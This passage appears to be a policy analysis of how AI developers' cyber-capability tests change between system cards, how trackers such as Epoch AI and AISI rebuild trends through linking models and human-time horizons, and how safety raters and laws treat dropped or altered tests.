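Keeping tasks private protects a test from leaked solutions, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what changed. Readers can work out from the reported figures for AISI's suite that an expert task disappeared between April and July, but they can't find out which one, as they could with a public benchmark.

Early access lets an evaluator influence a release decision, but the model may still be changing and there may be little time, as with Irregular's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The evaluator can correct for this by testing again after release, though two scores will then be in circulation.

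The developer also decides how much of an outside evaluation goes into its card. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI gave detailed figures from Irregular and AISI but described CAISI's results only in words. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 outperformed earlier GPT models on a set of CTFs, but gave no score to compare with the next model's. CAISI may have asked OpenAI to leave the score out, so its absence isn't evidence that OpenAI was hiding a poor result.

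In September 2026 OpenAI published none of AISI's task or range results in the cyber chapter for Astra. Anthropic had also left out the range results for Mythos 5.1. The Last Ones would have been especially useful for Astra, because Sol's recent score of 7 out of 10 left room for improvement and gave readers a figure to compare with Astra's. AISI may have run it, but the system cards include no result for it after July.

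## How trackers rebuild a trend from tests that keep changing

Groups that follow cyber capability over long periods, called trackers, have to build the trend from scores on different tests. Epoch AI links tests statistically through models that have scores on more than one of them. AISI and Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, instead measure each task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. Both methods can still work when a test is dropped, but neither works well once the best models solve almost every task, as they did on many cyber tests by spring 2026.

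### Linking tests through shared models

A linking model gives each AI model one number for its ability and each test one number for its difficulty, then predicts scores from the difference. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is the slope, which controls how quickly the score rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Much weaker models score near 0% and much stronger ones near 100%.

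Suppose three models have taken two tests, both with a slope of 1.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | – |
| Q | 88% | 27% |
| R | – | 73% |

The scale has no natural zero, so the analyst sets the old test's difficulty to 0. This puts P's ability at 0 and Q's at 2. Q scored 27% on the new test, which puts its ability one unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. R scored 73%, which puts its ability one unit above the difficulty, at 4. R is therefore four units ahead of P, although the two never took the same test.

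Without Q, the analyst knows only that P's ability equals the difficulty of the old test and that R's ability is one unit above the difficulty of the new one. If the new test's difficulty is 3, R's ability is 4 and R is much better than P. If it is −2, R's ability is −1 and R is worse than P. Both values fit the remaining scores perfectly, so more computation cannot show which is correct.

One shared model was enough in this example only because the slopes were assumed. If the new test's slope is unknown, the same scores fit a slope of 0.5 with R at 6 or a slope of 2 with R at 3, so R's lead over Q could be four units or one. A second shared model would determine the slope if scores had no noise. Because scores are noisy, Costa estimated that more than twenty shared models could be needed.

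Ho and colleagues based their fit on 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores they would have had if every model had been tested on every benchmark. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because models with more scores do more to link the benchmarks to one another.

Scores near the top of a test carry little information. Going from 98% to 99% takes the same gain in ability as going from 50% to 67%, since both double the odds of success. In *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026), a study of robots that uses a version of the model with equal slopes, the same doubling lifts a score of 90% only to 95%. A tracker therefore loses little when a developer drops a saturated test, but much more when the test still has room for higher scores, as CyScenarioBench did when Anthropic dropped it in September.

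An unnoticed change of tasks distorts a trend more than a gap in the data does, because it adds a wrong number. If a tracker had treated OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges as one test throughout 2025, then with a slope of 1, o3's 59% and GPT-5's 27% would have placed GPT-5 about 1.4 units below o3, mostly because OpenAI rebuilt the set in between.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

In June 2026 Epoch AI used a linking model to check whether Anthropic's Mythos Preview was as large an advance as the company had said. The linking model combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test how well an AI builds exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

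Those months are derived from points on an arbitrary scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score on Epoch AI's general index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If the cyber index rises at about the same pace, Mythos Preview's lead is roughly eight points.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes the current method. Epoch first fits general and cyber benchmarks together to estimate each test's difficulty and slope. It then holds those fixed and re-estimates each model's ability from its cyber scores alone. The first step helps connect cyber tests that have few models in common, but it relies on cyber ability rising and falling with general ability.

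The method also forces the cyber index to rise at about the same overall pace as the general one. Epoch therefore warns against using it to judge long-term progress within a domain. It can show that one model jumped ahead of its predecessors, and Epoch used it that way in June, but it can't show whether models' cyber skills have improved faster than their mathematical skills since 2024.

### Where the scores come from

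Epoch's list of sources for the June index has 15 entries. The grouping below counts entries and does not show how much weight each had in the result.

| Who published the scores | Entries |
|---|---|
| The models' developers, in system cards, reports and posts | OpenAI's CTFs, OpenAI's cyber range, CVE-Bench, CyScenarioBench, SCONE-Bench |
| Public leaderboards, with a few scores added from elsewhere | Cybench, CyberGym |
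| Benchmark makers and outside testers | AISI's CTFs, AISI's ranges, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, InterCode-CTF, NL2Bash, CTI-REALM, XBOW-Web |

About a third of the entries came from developers and about half from other testers. According to Epoch, much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, which tests models on flawed cryptocurrency contracts. Only SCONE-Bench is a developer's own test, so changes to the tests in OpenAI's system cards can't be the main reason for the lead.

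Those breaks probably matter more for the trend line that Mythos Preview is compared with, because many of the earlier models' scores come from OpenAI's cards. Epoch publishes its processed data, so an outsider could refit the index without the card scores and see how far the line moves.

Epoch handled one of the breaks by splitting OpenAI's CTFs into an "original" test, for o3 and earlier models, and a "refactored" one, for GPT-5 and later. This avoids the false drop from 59% to 27%. But by this description, no model belongs to both series, so they are connected only through other tests. The most direct evidence of how they compare, OpenAI's reruns of o3 and o4-mini on the rebuilt set, goes unused. The 63 challenges that OpenAI introduced in July would need a third series.

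CyScenarioBench was harder to handle because the reported scores for the same models changed within weeks. Epoch took 36.7% for Mythos 5 and 16.6% for Opus 4.8 from Anthropic's launch post in June. In July, Anthropic reported 47.0% and 24.4% for the same models, on nine challenges. Even if Anthropic had used 11 challenges in June and then dropped two that both models always failed, the June scores would rise only to about 45% and 20%, so something else probably changed too.

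Epoch confirmed with Irregular that the numbers were comparable across developers. It also identified Google DeepMind's v2 challenges as the same test and entered Gemini 3 Pro at 0%. Google DeepMind reported on 13 challenges and OpenAI on 11, but a score of zero is still safe to use because a model that fails all 13 also fails any subset of them.

Epoch also had to guess the highest score each test allows. ExploitGym estimates that 60–70% of its flaws can lead to full code execution, so Epoch treated 65% as the maximum. Epoch found that any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

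For CyberGym, Epoch assumed a maximum of 95% and suspected that even this was too high. The guess greatly affects the result. If Mythos Preview's score of 83.1% is taken at face value and the slope is 1, the model is 1.9 units above the test's difficulty with a maximum of 95%, and 3.1 units above it with a maximum of 87%. In November, Ding and Wu found inconsistencies in 22.4% of the tasks. This supports Epoch's suspicion but doesn't establish the true maximum, since models can pass some inconsistent tasks.

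Two other features of the data push the estimate of Mythos Preview's lead in opposite directions. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well. ExploitGym and ExploitBench are among these, so the estimated lead may be too large.

On the other hand, Epoch had to leave out Mythos Preview's success on AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, because the index uses the average number of steps completed and AISI had published only the number of completed runs. Including the result would probably have increased the lead. Neither effect has a published size, and the 90% interval doesn't cover them because Epoch calculates it by resampling the scores it has. Resampling can't correct a wrong assumption about a test or replace a missing result.

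The index can't show whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. Epoch knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, though it thought Anthropic's private OSS-Fuzz test came closest. So it checked public records, in which serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic was also giving out up to $100 million in credits for searches for flaws, so more searching may explain much of the rise, and Epoch left the question open.

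### Two versions of Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, observers disagreed about whether OpenAI had already caught up with Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported on 5 May that GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's company-network range in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had expected its lead to last 6 to 18 months, and Axios concluded that defenders' head start was "disappearing faster than expected".

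That was a fair reading of the scores. GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview by about three points on AISI's expert tasks, well within the margins of error. The blog monkfrom.earth lists those margins as 8.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 8.7 for Mythos Preview.

But AISI had tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which Epoch's index places close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April was stronger. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint completed the company range in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

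| Model | Company network (The Last Ones) | Industrial system (Cooling Tower) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

GPT-5.5's result had also risen, from 2 of 10 to 3 of 10. Neither range alone proves that the newer Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. If the two were equally able, a gap at least this large in Mythos Preview's favour would appear about 19% of the time on the first range and 11% on the second. Such gaps would appear on both ranges only about 2% of the time, so luck is a poor explanation for the two results together.

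Epoch gave the early and April versions separate entries in its index, so readers can see that the two sides were mostly describing different models. It also attributed some of the confusion to the first tests used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version, which were saturated and so hid much of the gap between the two models.

Cost is another reason for disagreement. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports a comparison by XBOW, a security company that had access to Mythos Preview. XBOW found that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money. So GPT-5.5 could be the better choice for a buyer on a fixed budget even if it trails in a test that sets the number of attempts.

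### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Time horizons avoid the need for shared models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, developed the method for software tasks. Testers estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, run the model on all of them, and fit a curve of success against human time:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(ln H − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Some testers prefer the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, which is always shorter. If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

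This method is the linking model, but it uses the time humans take on each task instead of an estimated difficulty. A tracker can swap old tasks for new ones without rerunning old models, as long as it measures human times the same way and keeps the harness and budget fixed. Those conditions are hard to meet. For example, AISI has timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and uses estimates for the rest.

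In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied the method to five cyber benchmarks, with tasks lasting from half a second to 25 hours. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and horizons were doubling about every five months. In *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters acknowledged clear limitations in this work, including that each model had a single attempt.

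Lyptus Research continued this work in 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, its study used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. It found that time horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex reached horizons of about three hours with a budget of two million tokens.

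The figures from 2025 and 2026 shouldn't be joined into one trend. Going from six minutes to 3.1 hours takes about five doublings, or 28 months at the newer rate, but the models came out roughly a year apart at most. Most of the jump must come from the new tasks, timings and test conditions. Lyptus's own trend avoids this problem because the 2026 study itself covers models back to GPT-2.

Raising the token budget can lengthen a model's measured time horizon as much as a new generation of models does. When the budget rose from two million tokens to ten million, GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At 5.7 months per doubling, that is equivalent to about ten months of progress.

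However, some of the gain may come from retrying failed tasks rather than from the larger budget. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed, which gave it a second chance at those tasks without retesting its successes. A model that solves each task half the time would reach 75% on average after such a rerun, even with the old budget. Rerunning every task at ten million tokens would separate the two effects.

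A horizon becomes impossible to measure when the model rarely fails. GPT-5.5 solved 292 of 316 tasks in Lyptus's collection, or 92%. The fit needs a range of task lengths over which success falls towards 50%, and 24 failures may not be enough to show that decline, particularly if some were on faulty or short tasks. The estimated horizon can then lie far beyond the length of the longest task, where there are no results to check it against.

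AISI has documented this problem in its own tests. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. AISI could still give lower limits for the two models' time horizons, but the upper limits were very loose.

AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens because success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate time horizons. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do, and its *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in range performance as computing budgets grew. A capped series can show whether models are improving under fixed conditions, but it shouldn't be used to estimate the length of attack that a well-funded group could automate.

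AISI's estimate of the doubling time also fell, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Leaving out any single model kept the second estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend. Its data included too few long tasks to settle the question. AISI is now building harder ranges with active defences.

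### How far test software can move a score

Both methods assume that a score depends mainly on the model and the task. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption by examining ten models' scores on eight cyber benchmarks with 48,662 questions. They checked each step in producing a score: the questions, the prompt, the model's run, the reading of its answer and the final average. They found 15 recurring faults that could change a score without any change in ability.

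One benchmark, RedSage-Bench, stopped a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before answering, so its output was cut off early and its answers were empty. Letting it finish, and ignoring the reasoning when reading the answer, raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

Changing the rule that picks the answer out of a model's output moved one model's score by 79.7 points, but such extremes are uncommon, and the median change among the eight affected models was 1.3 points. An error of 1.3 points can have little effect on an index that averages many tests. However, one empty run can seriously distort the index score of a model with few results, and Epoch AI includes a model in a domain-specific index with as few as two tests.

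When Berriche and colleagues ran all the benchmarks with one standard set of choices, nine of the ten models also moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. For one pair of similar tasks from different benchmarks, the rankings agreed so weakly that about 16 of the 45 pairs of models would be in opposite order, ignoring ties. They traced this largely to scoring rules, such as whether a partly correct answer earns credit.

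They also found some support for the idea behind linking models, since a single underlying dimension accounted for 95% of the variation across their 23 tasks. But the ten AI models ranged from small specialised ones to GPT-5.4, and a range that wide can hide smaller differences. The result is therefore weaker evidence that one number can rank leading models with different strengths.

The audit mostly covers question-and-answer tests, not CTFs or ranges, so its 80-point shifts shouldn't be applied to system cards. But the mechanism behind those shifts carries over, and it has been documented in an agent test, ExploitBench, where the reminders helped GPT-5.5 and hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro.

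### Charts, edited cards and newer snapshots

Trackers also have trouble getting exact scores. For five of the 15 entries in its June index, Epoch read at least some scores off published plots. Near the top of the scale, a one-point error can represent as large a difference in ability as 17 points in the middle. Developers or evaluators could remove this problem by publishing a small table of scores next to each chart.

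A card can change after a tracker has copied from it. Anthropic (2026) revised its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 11 June, two days after publication. According to the changelog, Anthropic replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on figures in three sections of one chapter, corrected the reported setting at which Fable 5 did best on a business simulation, and rewrote its account of one set of safeguards. The changelog lists no changes to cyber scores, but anyone who had copied the mislabelled figures would have recorded the wrong version of the model and could find the mistake from the changelog. SpaceXAI left no such record in July when it replaced Opus 4.8's 0.0% on CyberGym with 78.1%.

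Developers also copy scores from one another's cards. Anthropic generally takes its figures for other companies' models from those companies or from public leaderboards, though it ran some of the tests itself. The same score can therefore appear in several cards when nobody has repeated the test. A tracker who counted each appearance as a separate result would be too confident in the score.

Comparing scores across OpenAI's cards is also difficult. In its August card, OpenAI repeated its usual note that scores for earlier models come from their latest versions. It also warned that scores from older cards missing from its table should "generally not be considered directly comparable", because graders, datasets and other details change over time. The warning was about tests of disallowed content, but the same reason applies equally to the cyber tests.

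For several of OpenAI's tests, Epoch uses the most recent score when a model has more than one. This is sensible if the newer run corrected a fault. But if the score comes from an improved version of the model, plotting it at the original release date makes the older model look better than it was and the later gain look smaller. The rule can also change a model's score just because the test method changed. Applied to the August card, it would lower the cyber-range scores of three older models whose results hadn't changed, because OpenAI had removed two scenarios. These effects follow from the rule, but nobody has measured their size in the index.

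A model's name may refer to more than one version. From August, OpenAI had two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in use at once, one in ChatGPT and an older one in its coding and work products, and distinguished them by month. A dataset with a single row for "GPT-5.6 Sol" would repeat the confusion over Mythos Preview.

### What trackers record and what they leave out

Epoch AI says that a model's value on its general index may shift slightly when new data arrive, even if none of the model's own scores has changed. It also says that developers may report only flattering results, and it tries to limit this bias by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the broader complaint that forecasters lack both benchmarks that resist saturation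 and independent checks on influential models.

hugobowne's notes, *Epoch AI*, describe a version of the general index that Anthropic built for its own use, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. As in the example of models P and R, too few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so values on Anthropic's index can't be compared with values on Epoch's.

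Trackers can avoid the problem by running every model themselves. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), from an American consulting and defence contractor, tests models under consistent conditions. It grew from 18 models to 30 after its launch in September and keeps its earlier updates online, so readers can check old rankings. But this approach can't recover results for models that are no longer available, and it doesn't prevent saturation. In one update, a model took full control of the test network in every attempt at both scenarios.

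A clear version number makes a tracker's work much easier. In June Epoch AI released version 2 of FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported higher scores and similar rankings on the new version. The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that logs benchmark results, then listed the new scores under "v2", so readers who might never have seen the audit could tell that the benchmark had changed.

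The Aggregate Digest has headings for new scores and new leaders, but neither it nor the other trackers described here appears to list tests that developers have stopped reporting. In a linking model's data, a missing score looks the same whether the developer retired the test as saturated, never ran it on that AI model, or ran it and kept the result private. The fit leaves out missing scores whatever the reason. This does little harm when the test was retired as saturated, but it could overstate an AI model's ability when the developer kept the result private.

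## What raters and disclosure rules ask about changed tests

Raters, the outside groups that grade developers on safety testing and disclosure, have so far mostly asked whether a developer tested its latest model well, rather than whether the results can be compared with the previous model's. The same is true of the people who write reporting standards and laws. Both groups could ask what happened to a test that is missing from a card, whereas a tracker's software skips the missing score.

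### What the AI Safety Index grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compiles evidence on each company in grading sheets. A panel of seven experts then gives each company a letter grade in each domain, weighing the indicators as they see fit, and the institute averages their grades.

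Cyber tests count towards the Risk Assessment domain. One of its six indicators covers whether a company tests systematically for dangerous capabilities before release. Another covers how clearly the company explains its elicitation, meaning the tools, repeated attempts and other techniques it uses to get a model's best performance. An A requires comprehensive tests with "strong validity, reproducibility, and independent review". Neither the indicators nor the grading scale mentions comparison with earlier tests, so a developer could use entirely different cyber tests for each new model and still meet the written standard for an A.

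Dropping a test can still lower a grade if panel members decide coverage has become too thin. Human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people, are the clearest case because they have their own indicator. The 2026 sheet records that Anthropic ran them for Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, and that OpenAI had mentioned no randomised trial since its GPT-5 card. The institute listed the lack of such trials among the industry's main omissions. A missing uplift trial leaves an obvious blank, but all cyber tests share one cell of the sheet, which stays filled when one test replaces another.

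### OpenAI's entry in three editions

The Future of Life Institute's entries for OpenAI show how much of a change to a test the panel sees. The 2025 grades come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025*, published in July, and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*, published in December.

| | July 2025 (o3) | December 2025 (GPT-5) | July 2026 (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFs | 100, at three levels | Five categories, with no count or levels | Professional level, pass@12 from 16 attempts, saturated |
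| Cyber range | 2 scenarios | 5 scenarios | 15 scenarios |
| Tests on real software | None listed | None listed | CVE-Bench (34 of 40 tasks) and VulnLMP, an open-ended search for flaws |
| Outside cyber testers | None listed | Pattern Labs, now Irregular | Irregular, CAISI and AISI |
| Risk Assessment grade | C | B | C+ |

The Future of Life Institute's December entry doesn't mention that OpenAI had rebuilt its CTF set since the o3 card and warned against comparing the scores. It also leaves out the three difficulty levels, which OpenAI was still reporting for GPT-5. A panel member who compared the two entries would see that the cyber range had grown, but not that the CTFs had changed.

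The institute grades one flagship model per company in each edition, so it also skips some cards. It stopped collecting evidence for consecutive editions on 8 November 2025 and 3 June 2026. Between those dates, OpenAI published cards for at least four models before GPT-5.5, including the November card in which it dropped the two easier CTF levels. The July 2026 entry includes the term "professional-level" but doesn't mention that there had been other levels.

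OpenAI's largest changes came after the June cut-off. The 63 new challenges and the missing range date from July, and the switch to public exploit benchmarks dates from September. The Summer 2026 edition is still the one on the Future of Life Institute's home page, so the panel hasn't yet graded a card with these changes.

### What the old entries preserve

The grading sheets are a good archive of past tests, although the panel doesn't use them that way. They help answer two questions that the developers' cards leave open.

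The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 entry for Claude Opus 4 helps explain why Anthropic's February 2026 description of its CTFs didn't match the number of challenges it scored. The entry lists the same five counts as the description, from 15 web challenges to 4 network ones. The description was therefore at least nine months old by February, which supports the explanation that Anthropic had changed the set and kept the old text. The entry also lists 39 Cybench challenges. Anthropic ran 37 in February 2026 and 35 in April, so its version of that test shrank at least twice.

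Google DeepMind said in its Gemini 3 Pro report that it had retired its other cyber tests, but didn't name them. The December 2025 entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro lists three besides the key skills benchmark: InterCode-CTF, an in-house set and challenges from Hack The Box. The July 2026 entry for Gemini 3.1 Pro lists only the two versions of key skills and some outside testing, so the retired tests are very probably those three. Google DeepMind's Risk Assessment grade was C+ in both editions.

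The panel should also have asked why Anthropic's own network ranges disappeared from the sheets. Anthropic's entry included three network ranges in July 2025 and simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, built with Carnegie Mellon University, in December. The entry for Opus 4.7 lists no range of Anthropic's own, only a network attack simulation run by AISI. Moving through a network is among the skills that Anthropic's later tests don't cover.

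The sheets are also inconsistent as an archive. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the institute recorded 50 key skills challenges in July 2025 and eight in December. One figure may count individual challenges and the other groups of challenges, but a reader looking for breaks in the series would think the test had shrunk. The Opus 4.7 sheet gives the Cybench metric as pass@10 in one cell and as pass@1 with ten trials in another.

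The same entry notes that Anthropic kept the tests it had used for Mythos Preview "for comparability", but none of the institute's criteria specifically rewards developers for keeping the same tests.

### Why the grades moved

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D | D | D+ |
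| xAI | F | D | D- |

The published explanations of the Risk Assessment grades don't link any changes in the grades to changed cyber tests. In July 2026 reviewers criticised a narrow definition of dangerous capabilities, the absence of uplift trials, the lack of independent review and weak testing of models before internal use. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* (2025) gives each company recommendations, but none mentions dropped or altered tests. The closest is advice to Google DeepMind to test under more realistic conditions and adapt its cyber thresholds to the volume of attacks. Panel members' individual grades are confidential, so a member may have penalised a change without saying so publicly.

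The grades are also hard to compare over time because the panel that gives them has changed. It had six members in July 2025, eight in December and seven in July 2026, after one joined and two left. Each member weighs the evidence differently, and the institute does not report that the new panel regraded old sheets. Anthropic's fall from B to C+ could therefore come from weaker testing, stricter graders or both. The institute says it keeps its indicators "largely stable" so that readers can follow companies over time, and the same argument supports keeping or bridging cyber tests.

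Panel members do notice when companies change their promises. In July 2026 they compared successive safety frameworks and criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening pledges to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with that finding. Even then, the effect on grades is unclear, since Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-.

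Two other ratings are less suited to detecting changed tests. SaferAI, a research nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks. SaferAI's indicators, which the Future of Life Institute also uses, cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. One indicator is whether the company has measurable thresholds that trigger specific responses. Because these indicators apply to the framework, removing a test from a system card need not change the rating unless the framework names that test. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how open developers are about their models in general. Its October 2023 and May 2024 editions came out before any of the OpenAI changes described here.

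### STREAM, a checklist for test reports

STREAM is a standard for reporting evaluations. Its developers drew it up with people from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Its first version has 28 criteria and covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them judged each criterion independently, and all three then settled disagreements. They also sent their judgments to the companies for comment.

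Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one of the three reports, but no single test met nearly that many. The best-documented tests in the o3 and Claude reports met 11 of the applicable criteria, and the best in the Gemini report met five. None of the reports included an example question, full details of elicitation or a statement of what result would prove a conclusion wrong.

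One of their examples shows how the choice of test version can hide progress. OpenAI ran a virology test in a form with one correct answer per question, and o1 and o3 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models in a harder form that requires every correct answer, and o1 scored 35% and o3 44%. If OpenAI had switched to the harder form between the two models and published only one score for each, readers would have seen a fall from 59% to 44%, although o3 was the better model.

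STREAM addresses part of this problem by asking developers to say when they depart from a benchmark's standard method. This criterion would help with public benchmarks such as ExploitBench, but OpenAI's own CTF set has no published standard to depart from. The criterion also doesn't cover whether a test has changed since the developer's previous card.

The checklist also doesn't require a score for an earlier model. It calls for a human baseline where one makes sense, and for some other point of comparison where it doesn't. An earlier model could be that other comparison. Human baselines can also show roughly how much harder a new version of a test is than the old one, as long as comparable experts take both. But few of the cyber tests in system cards have a human baseline.

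A cyber version with the same questions would have filled several gaps in recent cards.

| STREAM's question | Cyber result that lacked an answer |
|---|---|
| How many items does the test have? | OpenAI's CTF scores from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to GPT-5.5 |
| How many runs did the developer make? | GPT-5.6 Sol's 96.7% on the 63 new CTFs |
| Which exact version of the model did it test? | GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench |
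| What happens under other test conditions? | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 76%, with no run limited to one context window |

Reed and colleagues' checklist would not have revealed a missing test, because they apply it only to tests that appear in a report. Using the checklist to grade reports could even reward omissions. In the o3 report, one biology test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria and another met 8 of 22, for an average of 46%. If OpenAI had left out the second test, the average would have risen to 55%.

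### What commentators catch

Reviewers who write about each card soon after release sometimes notice things that the raters don't. Two examples, each noticeable from a single card, are GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's lack of progress on Irregular's challenges in November 2025 and the missing pass mark for Anthropic's biology tests a year later.

A changed task set is harder to spot because readers have to compare two system cards carefully. The trade publications that repeated OpenAI's rise from 27% to 76% didn't do this. Commentary is a useful check on surprising results, but it isn't a reliable record of the tests.

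### What the laws ask for

The Future of Life Institute lists the legal provisions most closely related to each of its indicators. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must run "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations that are valid and reproducible. They must also use state-of-the-art elicitation and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators.

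These requirements favour changing tests. A saturated set of CTFs is hard to defend as state of the art, and a developer that improves its harness for every model is following the code. Each improvement can make new results incomparable with earlier ones. The code uses "reproducibility" to mean that someone could repeat a result, not that the result is comparable with last year's.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 instead require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under their own safety frameworks. A developer must publish these by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It can satisfy this requirement with results for the new model alone, which would not include tests it no longer runs.

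None of the provisions the institute lists requires a developer to explain why it changed a test or to rerun an older model. The list is a selection for graders, so other parts of the laws may impose such a duty.

Illinois offers the most promising route to enforcement. From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year to check, among other duties, whether they have followed their safety frameworks. The auditor gets unredacted material, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. An auditor could check whether a company had tested at least one earlier model on every replacement test, but perhaps only if the company's framework promised that it would.

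The US federal government has its own framework for evaluating frontier models, but *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House was not making it public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it covers changed tests.

### Should developers have to keep tests comparable?

The most obvious objection to such a duty is the added work. Reed and colleagues note that testing before release sometimes happens under severe time pressure, and extra runs on an old model would compete with safety work on the new one. But a developer can test the old model as soon as the new test is ready, which may be weeks before the new model is ready. It could also publish the comparison after release.

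The resources needed to run an older model depend on the test. Running one model on OpenAI's 63 CTFs takes 1,008 attempts, at 16 per challenge. A full run of CyberGym costs at most about $3,000 at the original limit of about $2 per task. ExploitGym is much more demanding. Its 869 tasks, at up to six hours each, could take 5,214 hours of running time, though many attempts can run in parallel. A random third of those tasks would be enough for a rough comparison, since a score near 30% would have a standard error of less than three percentage points.

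Critics could also object that the duty would keep bad tests in use. This is a good reason not to make developers run a saturated or leaked test indefinitely, but it is a weak objection to a short overlap, in which the developer runs an older model once on the new test and then retires the old test.

The hardest objection to lowering a grade whenever a test disappears is that it would give developers a reason not to publish experimental tests. Anthropic, which reported CyScenarioBench in one card and dropped it from the next, would do worse under such a rule than a company that had never run the test, even though its one set of results was informative. Developers might also keep a familiar heading and change the tasks under it, which is the hardest kind of break for readers to detect. Raters could avoid both problems by grading how developers explain a removal instead of the removal itself,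 and by asking about task sets instead of test names.

A change log would be enough for most of this. For the cyber range in August 2026, OpenAI could have explained in two or three sentences that it had removed Printer Queue and Simple Privilege Escalation, why it had done so, and that GPT-5.4's score had therefore gone from 73.3% to 69.2% with no new failures. OpenAI already keeps a running list of such changes, but it is incomplete. A voluntary log works better if somebody checks it against the previous card. The Future of Life Institute could do this by adding a row to its grading sheet for tests that appeared in the last edition and are now missing.

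Security justifies some exceptions. Explaining why a test became too easy could reveal to attackers which skills a model has gained, and publishing the tasks could spoil a private test. A useful log entry would usually avoid both risks, because it needs only the number of tasks changed, the reason in general terms and one older model's score. STREAM already has a workable rule for sensitive details, which lets a developer leave them out and still get credit if it says why and an outside party confirms what the report omits.
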